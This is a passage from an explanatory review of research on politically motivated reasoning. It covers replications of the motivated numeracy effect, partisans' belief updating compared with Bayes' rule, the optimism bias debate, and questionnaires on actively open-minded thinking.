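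Kahan and Peters replied that the failures might be due to small samples of whoever was available, and that a fair test needs a large sample that represents ordinary Americans. Kahan had already complained in 2013 that workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks online, lean liberal and that many of them have seen the CRT questions before. The objection has some merit, because if the effect depends on committed partisans who are also very good with numbers, a sample with few numerate conservatives could easily miss it.

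Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, designed their study to meet this objection. They used AmeriSpeak, a panel that recruits a random sample of American households, and one of the original researchers agreed beforehand that it was representative enough. The 2,355 participants, about twice as many as in the original, each saw a table about one of five issues: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. The researchers kept the four numbers from the original table and preregistered their analysis.

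Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the result suited their politics, and most of this gap remained after Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for participants' prior beliefs about the topic. But numeracy improved accuracy by almost the same amount for welcome and unwelcome results (slopes of 0.111 and 0.110; *p* = 0.94 for the difference). The difference was no larger among liberal Democrats or conservative Republicans taken separately.

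On gun control, the original topic, the pattern was even reversed. People with below-median numeracy were 19 points more accurate when the table suited their views, while people above the median were only 2 points more accurate. The reversal could be chance (*p* = 0.089). Only about 470 people saw each topic, somewhat fewer than saw a gun table in 2013, so this part of the study is no more precise than the original. Only taxation showed a pattern like the original one, and that pattern was not statistically significant either.

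| Study | Participants | Topic | More accurate on welcome tables? | Wider gap among the numerate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | 1,111 Americans | Gun ban | Yes | Yes |
| Kahan and Peters | 1,596 Americans | Gun ban | Yes | Yes |
| Nurse and Grant | 504 Australians | Climate change | Yes | Yes |
| Connor and colleagues | 746, mostly British | Immigration | Yes | No |
| Lind and colleagues | 1,015 | Refugees | Yes | No |
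| Maguire and colleagues | 1,114 Democrats and Republicans | COVID-19 | No | No gap to widen |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | 2,355 Americans | Five issues | Yes | No |

The table leaves out several smaller or mixed results. Stagnaro and colleagues counted one independent team that had replicated the wider gap among numerate people, six that had failed to, and three that had mixed results. Even if some of the failed replications were underpowered, an effect as large as the one reported in 2013 should have shown up more often.

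One later study partly supports the original. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, preregistered an experiment in which 1,000 adults saw either the gun table or the skin cream table. Numerate people were more biased when Yu and Opfer sorted participants by their existing attitude, but not when they sorted them by political identity. Numerate people may therefore check data against what they already think about an issue rather than what their party thinks. However, Stagnaro and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in their five issues and did not find it.

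A preregistered study published in November 2025 used news messages instead of tables. In it, 504 people in the UK rated 4,963 messages, and they favoured those that suited their motives on both political and nonpolitical topics. Scores on tests of cognitive reflection and of inhibitory control (the ability to suppress an automatic response) were at most weakly related to this bias. On political topics, greater reflection was more likely to go with slightly less bias than with slightly more, the opposite of what Kahan's account predicts. The results for inhibitory control were inconclusive.

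So partisan bias usually appears, but the evidence that numerical skill magnifies it is weak. This matters for the claim that identity protection is individually rational, because Kahan and colleagues wrote that if the bias serves people's interests, the best reasoners should show it most. A partisan gap that stays the same across skill levels does not rule out identity protection, but it removes the main evidence that smarter people are better at it. It also fits Stanovich and Toplak's view that myside bias is unrelated to intelligence.

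The funnel pattern in the surveys then needs another explanation, and the other two that Drummond and Fischhoff offer become more plausible. Educated people may be more likely to know what their party thinks, or may feel surer of what they know, and neither explanation requires them to be especially good at twisting data.

### Making the table easier to read

If partisans misread data because they stop at a quick answer they like, they should be less biased when the right answer takes no work. Gustafsson and colleagues tested this with a table of data on whether German towns that allowed Muslim prayer rooms saw more or less support for Islamic extremism. In the first of two experiments, 974 UK residents read either this table or the skin cream table, then saw the same table again with instructions for calculating the percentages. People were biased on the first attempt, and the instructions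 reduced the bias only slightly. In the second experiment, the second table already included the percentages, and the bias fell substantially.

The percentages themselves seem to have produced the improvement. Seeing the problem twice, or guessing that the help meant the first answer was wrong, could also have contributed. But the instructions in the first experiment gave people the same second chance and the same hint, and the bias barely changed. In an earlier experiment that Gustafsson and colleagues describe, researchers chose easier numbers but still left readers to work out the proportions. People made fewer mistakes, but the bias shrank only slightly.

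Other kinds of help also improved accuracy. Yu and Opfer drew the data on number lines, a format that helps children with proportions, and people were 75% more accurate than with tables, whether or not the topic was political. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, made people consider two competing interpretations of the data before they answered. Numerate people were then more likely than others to choose the correct interpretation when it contradicted their beliefs. The study had only 55 participants, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that numerate partisans can recognise an unwelcome answer when someone shows it to them. Publishers of data on disputed policies could therefore prevent many misreadings by printing the percentages next to the counts.

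## Partisans compared with Bayes' rule

Partisans may misread a table that embarrasses their side out of party loyalty, or because it contradicts what they already believed about the issue. Tappin and colleagues ran two experiments that take those earlier beliefs into account. They asked partisans how likely various political claims were to be true, gave them evidence of known strength, and compared their revised answers with those Bayes' rule prescribes.

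### Party loyalty or an earlier belief

Kahan and his colleagues could not tell whether people doubted a result out of party loyalty or because it contradicted what they already believed. Whenever they switched a result to offend a party, they also switched it to contradict what most of that party's members believed. The table that showed crime rising in cities with a gun ban embarrasses liberals as a group, but it also contradicts what many of them think about gun bans. A foreign criminologist with no interest in American parties might have come to the same view of gun bans after years of reading crime figures, and would also find the table surprising and look for a mistake in it.

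The ambiguity matters most for the claim that ability magnifies bias. Able people may check surprising results more thoroughly than others do, whatever the subject. Tappin and colleagues cite experiments on logic puzzles with no political content, in which people judged an argument partly by whether they already believed its conclusion. If able partisans judge gun data this way, their answers will differ by party even if none of them cares which party benefits.

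Stagnaro and colleagues measured people's prior beliefs and adjusted for them, and most of the partisan gap remained. Tappin and colleagues used Bayes' rule to calculate how far each person should move, given their prior beliefs. Earlier studies had also compared people's revised beliefs with Bayes' rule, but Tappin and colleagues knew of none that had done so to test whether ability magnifies political bias. In Taber and Lodge's 2006 study, people who did well on a political knowledge quiz tended to hold more extreme views after reading arguments for and against a policy. It was unclear whether those views had become too extreme, because no one had calculated where an unbiased reader would have ended up.

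### A signal that is right two times in three

For their first study, Tappin and colleagues recruited 501 American adults on Mechanical Turk and showed them 16 claims from fact-checking websites. Half the claims were favorable to Democrats and half to Republicans, and half of each set was true. One true claim was that unemployment had fallen to a 17-year low under Donald Trump, and one false claim was that only 10 cents of every dollar from the Clinton Foundation goes to charitable causes. Participants rated each claim from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true).

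After each rating, the computer displayed TRUE or FALSE. Participants knew that this signal was right two times in three, and they had to answer questions about it correctly before they could begin. After rating all 16 claims, they rated them again, with no reminder of their first ratings or the signals.

A true claim produces the signal TRUE two times in three and a false claim produces it one time in three, so TRUE doubles the odds that a claim is true and FALSE halves them. Tappin and colleagues give the example of Jane, who is 60% sure of a claim and then sees TRUE. Her odds should go from 1.5 to 3, which is a probability of 75%. Jane answers 80%, which is five percentage points above this Bayesian benchmark.

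The researchers scored such answers in two ways. The difference score is Jane's answer minus the benchmark, 80 − 75 = 5 points. The ratio score is her answer divided by the benchmark, 80 ÷ 75, or about 1.07. By both measures, she went slightly further than the signal justified. They took the logarithm of the ratio so that answers of half the benchmark and twice the benchmark count as equally wrong.

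| Benchmark | Answer | Difference score | Ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | +5 | 1.07 |
| 47% | 46% | −1 | 0.98 |
| 87% | 86% | −1 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 15% | +5 | 1.50 |

The first three rows are the researchers' own examples, and the last adds a case with a low benchmark. An error of five points has little effect on the ratio score when the benchmark is 75% but a large effect when it is 10%. A few answers about claims that someone thought almost certainly false can therefore dominate their ratio score, which may be why the ratio results were weaker than the difference results.

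### Better scorers came closer to the benchmark

Participants then took a seven-question version of the CRT. Tappin and colleagues averaged the size of each person's errors over the 16 claims, ignoring whether the person had moved too far or not far enough, and compared this average with the CRT score using Kendall's τ (tau). This is the share of pairs of people in which the person with the higher CRT score made larger errors, minus the share in which that person made smaller ones.

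| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 492 | 992 |
| What they knew about the signals | Right two times in three | Right more often than not |
| CRT score and size of error, difference score (τ) | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| CRT score and size of error, ratio score (τ) | −0.06 (could be chance) | −0.07 |
| Change in position per CRT question, welcome signals | +0.98 points | +1.50 points |
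| Change in position per CRT question, unwelcome signals | −0.76 points | +0.47 points |

A τ of −0.20 means that, leaving ties aside, the better scorer in a pair of participants came closer to the benchmark about 60% of the time. If both measures followed a bell curve, this would correspond to an ordinary correlation of about −0.3. On the ratio score the figure is only about 53%, and in the first study the association was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.086).

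The second study addressed the objection that some people in the first may not have believed the signals were right exactly two times in three. If high scorers trusted the stated figure more than others did, they would have come closer to the benchmark without being any better at combining evidence with their earlier beliefs. So Tappin and colleagues told people only that the signals were right more often than not. After each signal, participants used a slider to say how accurate they thought the signals were overall, and the researchers used that figure to calculate each person's benchmark. If Jane is 70% sure of a claim and sees TRUE, she should end up at about 90% if she thinks the signals are 80% accurate, and at about 74% if she thinks they are 55% accurate. The link between CRT scores and closeness to the benchmark hardly changed.

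Steadier ratings alone can't explain why high scorers came closer to the benchmark in the first study. People's ratings change even when they learn nothing, and low scorers' ratings might change more. But when the researchers reran the study with the signals hidden and scored people the same way, high scorers came no closer to the benchmark than low scorers did.

But high scorers may have remembered the signals better. Participants gave their second ratings after seeing 16 signals in a row, with nothing to remind them which signal had gone with which claim. Low scorers more often changed their ratings in the opposite direction to the signal, as one would expect if they had missed or forgotten some signals. How well people remembered what they had read was also the best predictor of whether they used a correction to a news report. Tappin and colleagues suggest that future studies should ask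 people to confirm each signal and give their new rating straight away.

### A bias that ran backwards

The other question was whether high scorers favoured their own party more. A signal was welcome if it was TRUE for a claim that flattered the person's party or FALSE for one that flattered the other party. Bias would mean revising beliefs too much after welcome signals or too little after unwelcome ones.

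At first sight, the results support Kahan. In both studies and on both scores, the effect of CRT scores differed significantly between welcome and unwelcome signals (*p* values from 0.009 to 0.046). The last two rows of the table show the pattern on the difference score. In the first study, for each extra question they got right, people moved about one point further after welcome signals and three quarters of a point less far after unwelcome ones. From no questions right to all seven, the difference between movement after welcome and unwelcome signals therefore changes by about 12 points. In the second study, it changes by about 7 points.

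Tappin and colleagues nevertheless concluded, from comparing each group with Bayes' rule, that ability did not magnify bias. In the first study, high scorers revised their beliefs by about the right amount after both welcome and unwelcome signals. In the second, they revised too little, by similar amounts after both. Low scorers revised too much after unwelcome signals and too little after welcome ones, the reverse of partisan bias. The gap between responses to welcome and unwelcome signals changed with ability because this reverse bias disappeared.

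Careless answering can produce a backwards bias. Suppose a partisan is 80% sure of a flattering claim, ignores the signal and answers 50% the second time. If the signal was TRUE, the benchmark was 89%, so the answer is 39 points too low. If it was FALSE, the benchmark was 67%, so the answer is 17 points too low. The partisan seems to underreact to good news about their party and overreact to bad news, even though the party played no part in the second answer. Tappin and colleagues similarly suggest that, because partisans start out believing claims that flatter their side, random changes in their ratings have more room to go against their party than in its favour.

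If this explanation is right, the low scorers need not be biased against their own party, but the high scorers become harder to judge. Noise presumably pushes their ratings towards a backwards bias too, only less. Some real bias in favour of their party could then cancel out the effect of the noise and make them look neutral. The experiment with hidden signals could settle the matter if the backwards bias showed up there at the same size, but the result that Tappin and colleagues highlight from it concerns the overall size of errors.

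Even so, the reading seems mostly right. On Kahan's account, the best reasoners should be the most skilled at resisting unwelcome evidence, but in the second study people with higher scores moved, if anything, slightly further after unwelcome signals than people with lower scores. Any bias hidden among the higher scorers would also have to be about as large as the leftover noise, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

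It is less certain how far the result extends. The claims were partisan, but none concerned an issue as entrenched as gun control or affirmative action, and participants showed little political bias overall. The signal was also a single word from a computer, so a skilled partisan had no argument or sampling method to criticize. Finally, the benchmark takes each person's first rating as given, so someone whose first rating came from wishful thinking could still get a perfect score.

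### Moving too little and moving too much

In the second study, people at every CRT score revised their beliefs less than Bayes' rule required, given their own estimates of the signals' accuracy. Part of this may be due to the slider they used to give those estimates, which ran from 51% to 99%. Anyone who left it near the middle put the signals' accuracy at about 75%, when it was 67%, so Bayes' rule required a larger revision from them. But psychologists have known since the 1960s that people tend to revise too little, which they call conservatism.

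The classic experiments, by Lawrence Phillips and Ward Edwards (1966) among others, used bags of coloured chips. *Understanding and Supporting Belief Accuracy in a Digital World* (Burton, 2022) describes a bag that holds either 70% red and 30% blue chips or the reverse. Participants see some chips drawn from it and estimate the probability that the bag is mostly red. Under Bayes' rule, each red chip multiplies the odds that the bag is mostly red by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. If the draws contain three more red chips than blue, the odds are about 12.7 to 1, or 93%. Participants' estimates moved in the right direction from 50%, but not nearly far enough.

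Economists have since found that this depends on how strong the evidence is. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, note that a survey of 21 earlier papers, covering some 500 experimental treatments, contained none in which people saw a single signal that was less than 60% accurate. They told 500 people about two decks of cards, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds. A computer showed each participant one card from a deck picked at random, and the participant estimated how likely it was to have come from each deck. The researchers varied the mix of suits so that a card's accuracy as a signal ranged from barely better than chance to about 95%.

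Almost everyone moved in the right direction, but people did not distinguish enough between strong and weak cards. In Augenblick and colleagues' formula, people on average treat evidence of strength *S*, the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, as if its strength were 0.88 × *S*<sup>0.76</sup>. The table applies the formula to someone who starts at 50%.

| Correct answer | Typical answer |
|---|---|
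| 52% | 53% |
| 55% | 56% |
| 60% | 61% |
| 67% | 66% |
| 80% | 76% |
| 90% | 83% |
| 95% | 88% |

The typical person treats the 52% card as about 1.6 times as strong as it is and the very weakest cards as twice as strong, although these errors look tiny at the top of the table. People move too much when a signal's accuracy is below about 64% and too little when it is above that. The signals in the first study by Tappin and colleagues were 67% accurate, which is very close to where the average person makes the smallest systematic error. That fits the finding that people in that study were close to the benchmark on average, but it also means the study could reveal little about how partisans handle much weaker or much stronger evidence.

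Augenblick and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's uncertainty about the strength of evidence. People can see which conclusion a card supports but have only a rough idea of how strongly, so they lean towards a middling estimate, which is too high for weak evidence and too low for strong evidence. Someone with no idea of a card's strength would adjust their belief by the same amount every time.

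The same pattern showed up outside card games. Five hundred basketball fans estimated a team's chances of winning before and after it scored. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, when a lead is weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted in the fourth. To study betting and financial markets, where nobody knows the correct probability, the researchers used a property of Bayes' rule. They measured movement by squaring each change in a probability *p* and adding the squares, and uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*). For someone who follows the rule, total movement should on average equal the fall in uncertainty. If the probability of winning a bet jumps from 50% to 100%, movement is 0.25 and uncertainty falls by 0.25. If the probability first goes to 60% and back to 50%, movement is 0.27 for the same fall in uncertainty. Prices of options on the S&P 500 share index moved too much when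 the outcome was months away, and about the right amount or too little in the last two weeks.

In the card experiment, people with low CRT scores made larger errors in both directions. They revised their beliefs more than high scorers when the evidence was weak and less when it was strong. Whether better reasoners look flexible or stubborn therefore depends on how strong the evidence is. A researcher who used only weak evidence and counted larger revisions as open-mindedness would conclude that low scorers were more open-minded.

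This pattern has limits too. In *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, Bastianello and Imas (2026) argue that the strength of evidence usually depends on several features of a situation, some of which people neglect. Someone who neglects only one will overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, but someone who neglects several may overreact to both. Their experiments support this.

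### Good news and bad news about oneself

Party loyalty is only one reason to want something to be true, and people have a more direct interest in their own intelligence, looks and health. In 2011, the economists David Eil and Justin Rao studied how people revised their beliefs after feedback on how they ranked against others in intelligence and attractiveness. People followed Bayes' rule fairly closely when the news was good. When it was bad, their revisions were more erratic and depended less on the strength of the feedback. In a comparison task with nothing personal at stake, the direction of the evidence made no difference.

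The best-known work in this area comes from the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and her colleagues. In their 2011 study, 19 participants estimated their own chance of suffering misfortunes such as divorce, learned how common each one was in the population, and then estimated their own chance again. They revised their estimates more when a misfortune was less common than they had first estimated than when it was more common. Sharot's team called this optimistic belief updating. If the effect is real, telling people the average risk of a disease will reassure those who overestimate their risk more than it alarms those who underestimate it.

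Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) objected in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* that the method can make unbiased people look optimistic. One problem is that a person's own risk depends on more than the average. Burton illustrates this with an invented person called Sam, who thinks that half of all people get divorced but puts their own chance at 5% because they don't intend to marry. Sam then learns that the true figure is 45%. Because 45% is higher than Sam's 5%, the method classes this as bad news that should raise Sam's estimate. But divorce is less common than Sam thought, so by Bayes' rule the estimate should fall to about 4%. If it does, the method records a move in the wrong direction.

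The other problem is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Most misfortunes are fairly rare, which Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* identifies as the main source of the apparent optimism. If the true figure is 10%, someone who guessed too low can be at most 10 points out, while someone who guessed too high might be 40 points out. Comparing only people with errors of equal size doesn't fully solve this. Suppose someone's odds of a misfortune are 0.4 times the average person's, and they believe the average risk is 50%. Their own risk is then 29%. If the average turns out to be 65%, their risk rises by 14 points, but if it turns out to be 35%, their risk falls by only 11. For someone whose odds are 2.5 times the average, the rise is 11 points and the fall is 14. An unbiased group could therefore look optimistic or pessimistic depending on the events the researchers picked.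 Shah and colleagues found no evidence of bias in their own five experiments.

Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, then tried the method on events nobody cares about, such as whether the next shop they visit has air conditioning. Nobody can be optimistic about such events, so any lopsidedness must come from the method. Across three studies with 300 people, participants revised by an average of 10.8 points when an event was less common than their estimate and by 3.7 when it was more common. About a quarter of all trials had the same fault as Sam's. Sorting trials correctly shrank the gap by 63% to 78%. Other ways of analysing the data gave conflicting answers.

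Garrett and Sharot (2023), who defend the method, argue in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* that Burton and colleagues created the problem themselves. In the original task, all the true figures lie between 10% and 70% and people may answer only between 3% and 77%, which leaves equal room on both sides. Burton and colleagues let people answer from 0% to 100%, while their true figures averaged 38% by their own account. That leaves more room to move down toward the true figure than up toward it. Garrett and Sharot ran a new study of 100 people with the original limits and found no gap for neutral events (*p* = 0.74).

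Garrett and Sharot also analysed their new data with the other methods that Burton and colleagues had used. They found no gap in a regression either, but they found a statistically significant one in both comparisons with Bayes' rule. People fell further short of the benchmark when they learned that an event was less common than they had estimated than when they learned that it was more common. Garrett and Sharot present the study as a failure to replicate Burton and colleagues' result, which is accurate for the main analysis. But the study also supports the critics' broader complaint, because whether a gap appeared depended on the method of analysis.

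Both sides now agree that a lopsided set of events can create the appearance of bias, but they disagree about whether the original design avoids this problem. The new study was not preregistered and did not include misfortunes, so it can't show that the optimism found with misfortunes is real. Eil and Rao's result is harder to dismiss because their feedback had a known strength and did not depend on what people privately knew about their own risks. It is reasonable to believe that people discount bad news about themselves to some degree, but estimates of the size of the effect are unreliable in any study that compares personal risks with population averages.

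### Holding two explanations in mind

Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues, in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, studied whether ordinary people polarize in a case where good reasoners should. They used a task from Jern, Chang and Kemp in which a patient has one of four invented diseases, two "allozedic" and two "hypozedic". A test names the right disease 70% of the time. Two tests give different results, one naming an allozedic disease and the other a hypozedic one.

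The 314 participants had each seen one of two charts showing how common the diseases were. On one chart, the hypozedic disease named by the test was common and the allozedic one was rare, so someone who began 65% sure that the patient had a hypozedic disease should have become 83% sure. The other chart was a mirror image, so the same test results should have left those who saw it 83% sure of an allozedic disease. In a different condition, the tests named the other variant of each type, and both groups should have ended at 50%.

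People were better at becoming less confident when the evidence called for it than at becoming more confident. When the evidence should have brought the groups together, people became much less confident (*d* = 0.86). When it should have driven the groups apart, 45% of people became more confident in their original view, compared with 31% in a control condition, but average confidence rose no more than it did in the control condition.

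Gelpí and colleagues compared these answers with computer models that consider only a limited number of explanations at once. Each model weights its explanations by how well they predict the test results and replaces those that predict poorly. With 100 explanations, the model behaves almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires. With two, it tends to drop the less obvious possibilities and to move too little. The model with two explanations fitted people's answers best, though in this first study it was only modestly better than a model with ten. The researchers think this may help explain why backfire effects are so hard to find in experiments, since people with limited attention barely move apart even when the evidence justifies it.

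In a second study, with 1,206 people, the researchers tried to add a financial motive. Participants read about a problem in their home state, such as acid in the lakes, that had two possible kinds of cause. Some also read that fixing one kind would raise their own taxes by 5%. This group rated the issue as more personally relevant but did not revise their beliefs differently from the others, and models that included wishful thinking fitted worse than the model without it. People who felt most affected by the tax moved slightly towards the explanation that would raise their taxes, the opposite of what motivated reasoning predicts. However, an imaginary tax is a weak motive, and the last pattern came from an unplanned analysis.

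People's starting beliefs did differ with their politics. Whichever cause the chart favoured, liberals and moderates were initially more confident that human activity had made the lakes or soil acidic than that natural geology had, while conservatives showed no such preference.

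## Questionnaires that ask how open-minded people are

Questionnaires take much less work than experiments that compare people's revisions with Bayes' rule. The best-known questionnaires on open-mindedness measure actively open-minded thinking (AOT), the disposition to seek and weigh evidence against one's own view. High scorers do better on a wide range of reasoning problems, but they seem to favour their own side about as much as low scorers do.

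### From Baron's idea to thirteen statements

The psychologist Jonathan Baron coined the term "actively open-minded thinking" (AOT) in 1985. He and his colleagues see its core as avoiding myside bias and overconfidence in conclusions one already favours. In 1997 Stanovich and his colleague Richard West produced the first widely used AOT scale. Some of its statements concerned evidence against one's beliefs, and others concerned hasty decisions or leaving a question open, such as "There is nothing wrong with being undecided about many issues". Stanovich and West also borrowed statements from existing questionnaires on dogmatism and openness.

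Stanovich's group added nine statements in 1999 about whether people should give up beliefs that the evidence contradicts, and by 2007 the scale had 41. The group then began removing statements because, as Stanovich and Toplak explain, some borrowed ones measured related traits and others favoured one side of politics. One was about looking to religious authorities for moral decisions. No matching statement mentioned secular authorities, so people lost points for relying on a theologian but not for relying on a university ethicist.

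A 30-statement version followed in 2016 and a 13-statement version in 2023. People rate each statement from 1 (disagree strongly) to 6 (agree strongly), with no neutral option. Agreeing that "People should revise their conclusions in response to relevant new information" raises the score, while agreeing that "Intuition is the best guide in making decisions" lowers it.

Other researchers had found problems with the long version, which has 41 statements. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman (2018) found that the statements measured four separate things, and that only one of these, resistance to facts, was closely related to superstition and trust in alternative medicine. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, cite a later analysis in which Janssen and colleagues could not find any set of the statements that validly ranked people by open-mindedness. The short version keeps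 mostly the kind of statement that worked in the 2018 analysis, so it should do better, but the Janssen result is a reason to check whether it does.

### What high scorers do better

The strongest evidence for the questionnaire comes from the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, a battery of 20 subtests that Stanovich's group published in 2016. The subtests cover skills such as reasoning about probability and avoiding overconfidence. Scores on the 30-statement version of the AOT correlated with performance on all 20 subtests, and still predicted performance on 17 of them after the researchers accounted for cognitive ability, so the questionnaire measures something that intelligence tests don't.

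Stanovich and Toplak think these questionnaires measure a readiness to set aside one's first response and imagine alternatives. Many problems in this field have a tempting wrong answer. In one, people read about Linda, who cares deeply about social justice, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. Many choose the feminist bank teller, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Intelligence tests rarely include such tempting wrong answers, and their instructions make clear what kind of answer to look for. Someone can therefore have the skill to solve the Linda problem but not use it.

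People who score high on AOT are also less superstitious (correlations from −0.38 to −0.59 in studies by Stanovich's group) and believe fewer conspiracy theories (mostly −0.2 to −0.5), and other researchers have linked AOT to accurate forecasting. Careless agreement can inflate the correlations with superstition and conspiracy belief more easily than those with reasoning problems. On the 13-statement version, agreeing with eight of the statements lowers the score, so people who tick "agree" without much thought would score below the midpoint and would also seem to believe in superstitions and conspiracy theories.

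### When "belief" means faith

In studies by Stanovich's group, more religious people scored lower on AOT, with correlations between −0.25 and −0.40, but other teams reported correlations from −0.58 to −0.70. Stanovich and Toplak point out that a correlation of −0.70 between two noisy measures could mean an almost perfect relationship, so psychologists would in effect be telling the public that religious people are closed-minded by definition.

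The teams that found the strongest links used short scales in which at least half of the statements were of the kind added in 1999, compared with 24% to 30% in the group's own scales. A typical one is "Beliefs should always be revised in response to new information or evidence". Stanovich and Toplak suspect that religious readers take this to be about God, while secular readers think of something easy to give up, such as a preference for Pepsi over Coke. Secular readers might agree less readily if the statement asked them to reconsider their vote against Donald Trump. Stanovich and Toplak say the problem did not occur to them when they wrote the statements, perhaps because they were all secular.

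Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2020), in *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence*, built an eight-statement scale that focuses on whether beliefs should follow evidence. In their first study, of 375 Americans online, scores correlated at 0.65 with pro-science beliefs, −0.61 with conservative opinions and 0.52 with scepticism about God. To test the effect of the wording, they then gave 539 other Americans either the original scale or one that asked about "opinions" instead of "beliefs". On the original scale, 43% scored at or below the midpoint, which suggests resistance to evidence, compared with 20% on the "opinions" version. The average score was about half a standard deviation higher on the "opinions" version.

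Part of that gap may have nothing to do with religion. Pennycook and colleagues also rewrote one statement so that agreeing with it raised the score instead of lowering it. That change alone would give higher scores to people who agree with everything. People may also see opinions as matters of taste, which are easier to change than beliefs about facts. But the correlation with religion is harder to explain this way, and Stanovich and Toplak report that replacing "belief" with "opinion" cut one such correlation from −0.42 to −0.20.

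Liberals score higher than conservatives even when researchers avoid the word "belief", with correlations of 0.2 to 0.4. But the questionnaire measures more than liberalism. Stanovich and Toplak, in *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, tested this with claims that liberals tend to like, such as the claim that Trump's campaign staged the July 2024 attempt on his life. Liberals were more likely to believe it (a correlation of 0.34), but people with high AOT scores were less likely to (−0.15), although AOT and liberalism correlated at 0.36. These figures imply a correlation of about −0.31 between AOT and believing the claim among people with the same ideology. A habit of agreeing with everything could account for some of this correlation too.

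### A bias that high scorers share

Stanovich's group expected people with high AOT scores to show less myside bias. In one study, participants wrote arguments for and against their positions on several issues. They wrote more arguments for their own side, and this imbalance was as large among people with high AOT scores as among people with low ones. Another study measured the bias in writing arguments and in judging evidence, and correlated each measure with AOT and need for cognition. None of the four correlations was significant.

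But in the group's earliest studies, people with high AOT scores were better at evaluating arguments, whatever their cognitive ability. Similarly, in the largest study of numeracy and partisan data, numerate people read the tables more accurately but were no less biased.

Kahan and Jonathan Corbin (2016) compared scores on a short AOT questionnaire with answers about whether the earth is warming mainly because of human activity, in a nationally representative sample of 1,600 Americans. Hansen (2016), a climate sceptic who disputes their interpretation, quotes the main result in the post *Perversions of open-minded thinking on climate change*. Acceptance of human-caused warming rose with AOT scores among left-leaning people and fell slightly among right-leaning people, so the two groups differed most among people with the highest scores.

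Kahan and Corbin offered three explanations. First, political conflict over facts may not come from closed-mindedness on the right. Second, open-minded people may be more proficient thinkers, and proficient thinkers may align more closely with their group, as in Kahan's account of numeracy. Third, the questionnaire may not measure any real disposition. The results from the 20 subtests strongly suggest that it measures something, but it could be something other than willingness to face unwelcome evidence.

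Baron replied in *Comment on Kahan and Corbin* (2017) that open-minded thinking may mainly affect which political side people choose, which could produce the result. For example, if 100 open-minded and 100 closed-minded people all grew up conservative, 50 of the open-minded might come to accept human-caused warming, and 40 of those might also become liberals. Among the closed-minded, 20 might accept it and none change sides. A survey would then find that 10 of the 60 remaining open-minded conservatives accept it (17%), compared with 20 of the 100 closed-minded ones (20%). Open-mindedness would appear to make conservatives slightly less accepting, even though it had more than doubled acceptance among people raised conservative. Baron's explanation fits the link between AOT and liberalism, but a single survey can't confirm it because researchers would have to follow people as their politics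 changed.

The result has also not held up well. In *Reducing motivated reasoning on controversial science*, Eichmeier and Stenhouse set out to study how several dispositions and other influences jointly affect biased thinking, because earlier researchers had usually considered only one or two. According to Stanovich and Toplak, a study from Neil Stenhouse's group found no significant evidence that the ideological gap on climate change depended on AOT scores. In a follow-up where people rated the strength of arguments, AOT scores were unrelated to how much they favoured their own side. Conservatives scored lower on the questionnaire in these studies but were no more biased than liberals.

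Pennycook and colleagues found that their scale predicted beliefs better among Democrats than among Republicans. This difference would produce a pattern like Kahan and Corbin's on any question where Democrats lean towards the scientific view. So the evidence that open-minded people are more polarized is mixed, but there is very little evidence that they are less polarized.

### Why the questionnaire might miss this bias

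Stanovich and Toplak suggest that strong convictions are much harder to set aside than ordinary beliefs. AOT scores do predict who avoids belief bias, in which knowledge of the world interferes with logic. For example, many people accept the argument that all living things need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are living things. The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises, since non-living things, such as car batteries, might need water too. Rejecting this argument is unlikely to feel threatening, whereas giving up a political or moral conviction can feel like a betrayal.

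They also argue that myside bias mainly concerns beliefs that evidence can't settle directly, such as the belief that Americans spend too much on health care. That part of the explanation is weaker, because partisans also disagree about factual questions, such as whether gun bans reduce crime and whether humans are warming the planet. Emotional commitment seems to matter more than whether a claim is testable.

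High scorers may also fail to notice that there is anything to set aside. The Linda problem contains two conflicting cues, and most people sense the conflict even when they get the answer wrong. Someone who lists arguments for their own position may feel no such conflict, so nothing prompts them to reconsider, even if they are generally willing to. Baron argues that people who agree with the questionnaire are endorsing a standard of good thinking. They may meet it on most subjects but not on the few they care about most.

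The most convincing explanation may be that myside bias depends mainly on the issue and is hardly a trait at all, so a questionnaire about a person's general outlook can't predict it. Stanovich and Toplak report that people who are very biased on one issue are not especially likely to be biased on another, while some issues reliably produce more bias than others. Similarly, in the political studies by Bowes and colleagues, how far people revised one belief only weakly predicted how far they revised the next.

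Measurement noise could hide a modest link between AOT and myside bias. Researchers often score myside bias as a difference, such as the number of arguments someone gives for their own side minus the number against it. Suppose each count has a reliability of 0.7 and the two correlate at 0.5. The difference then has a reliability of 0.4, and a true correlation of 0.3 with AOT would show up as about 0.17. Researchers would need around 270 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The null results are therefore better evidence against a strong link than against a weak one.

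### Professed humility and actual revision

Intellectual humility means recognising that one's beliefs may be wrong, and psychologists usually measure it by questionnaire too. Few people want to describe themselves as arrogant. In *Centrists are (probably) less biased*, Dorst argues that people's answers partly reflect what their community admires, and mentions evidence that self-reported humility does not correlate with objective measures. In 2019, however, Leor Zmigrod and colleagues linked humility to intelligence and to cognitive flexibility, the ability to adapt when situations or rules change.

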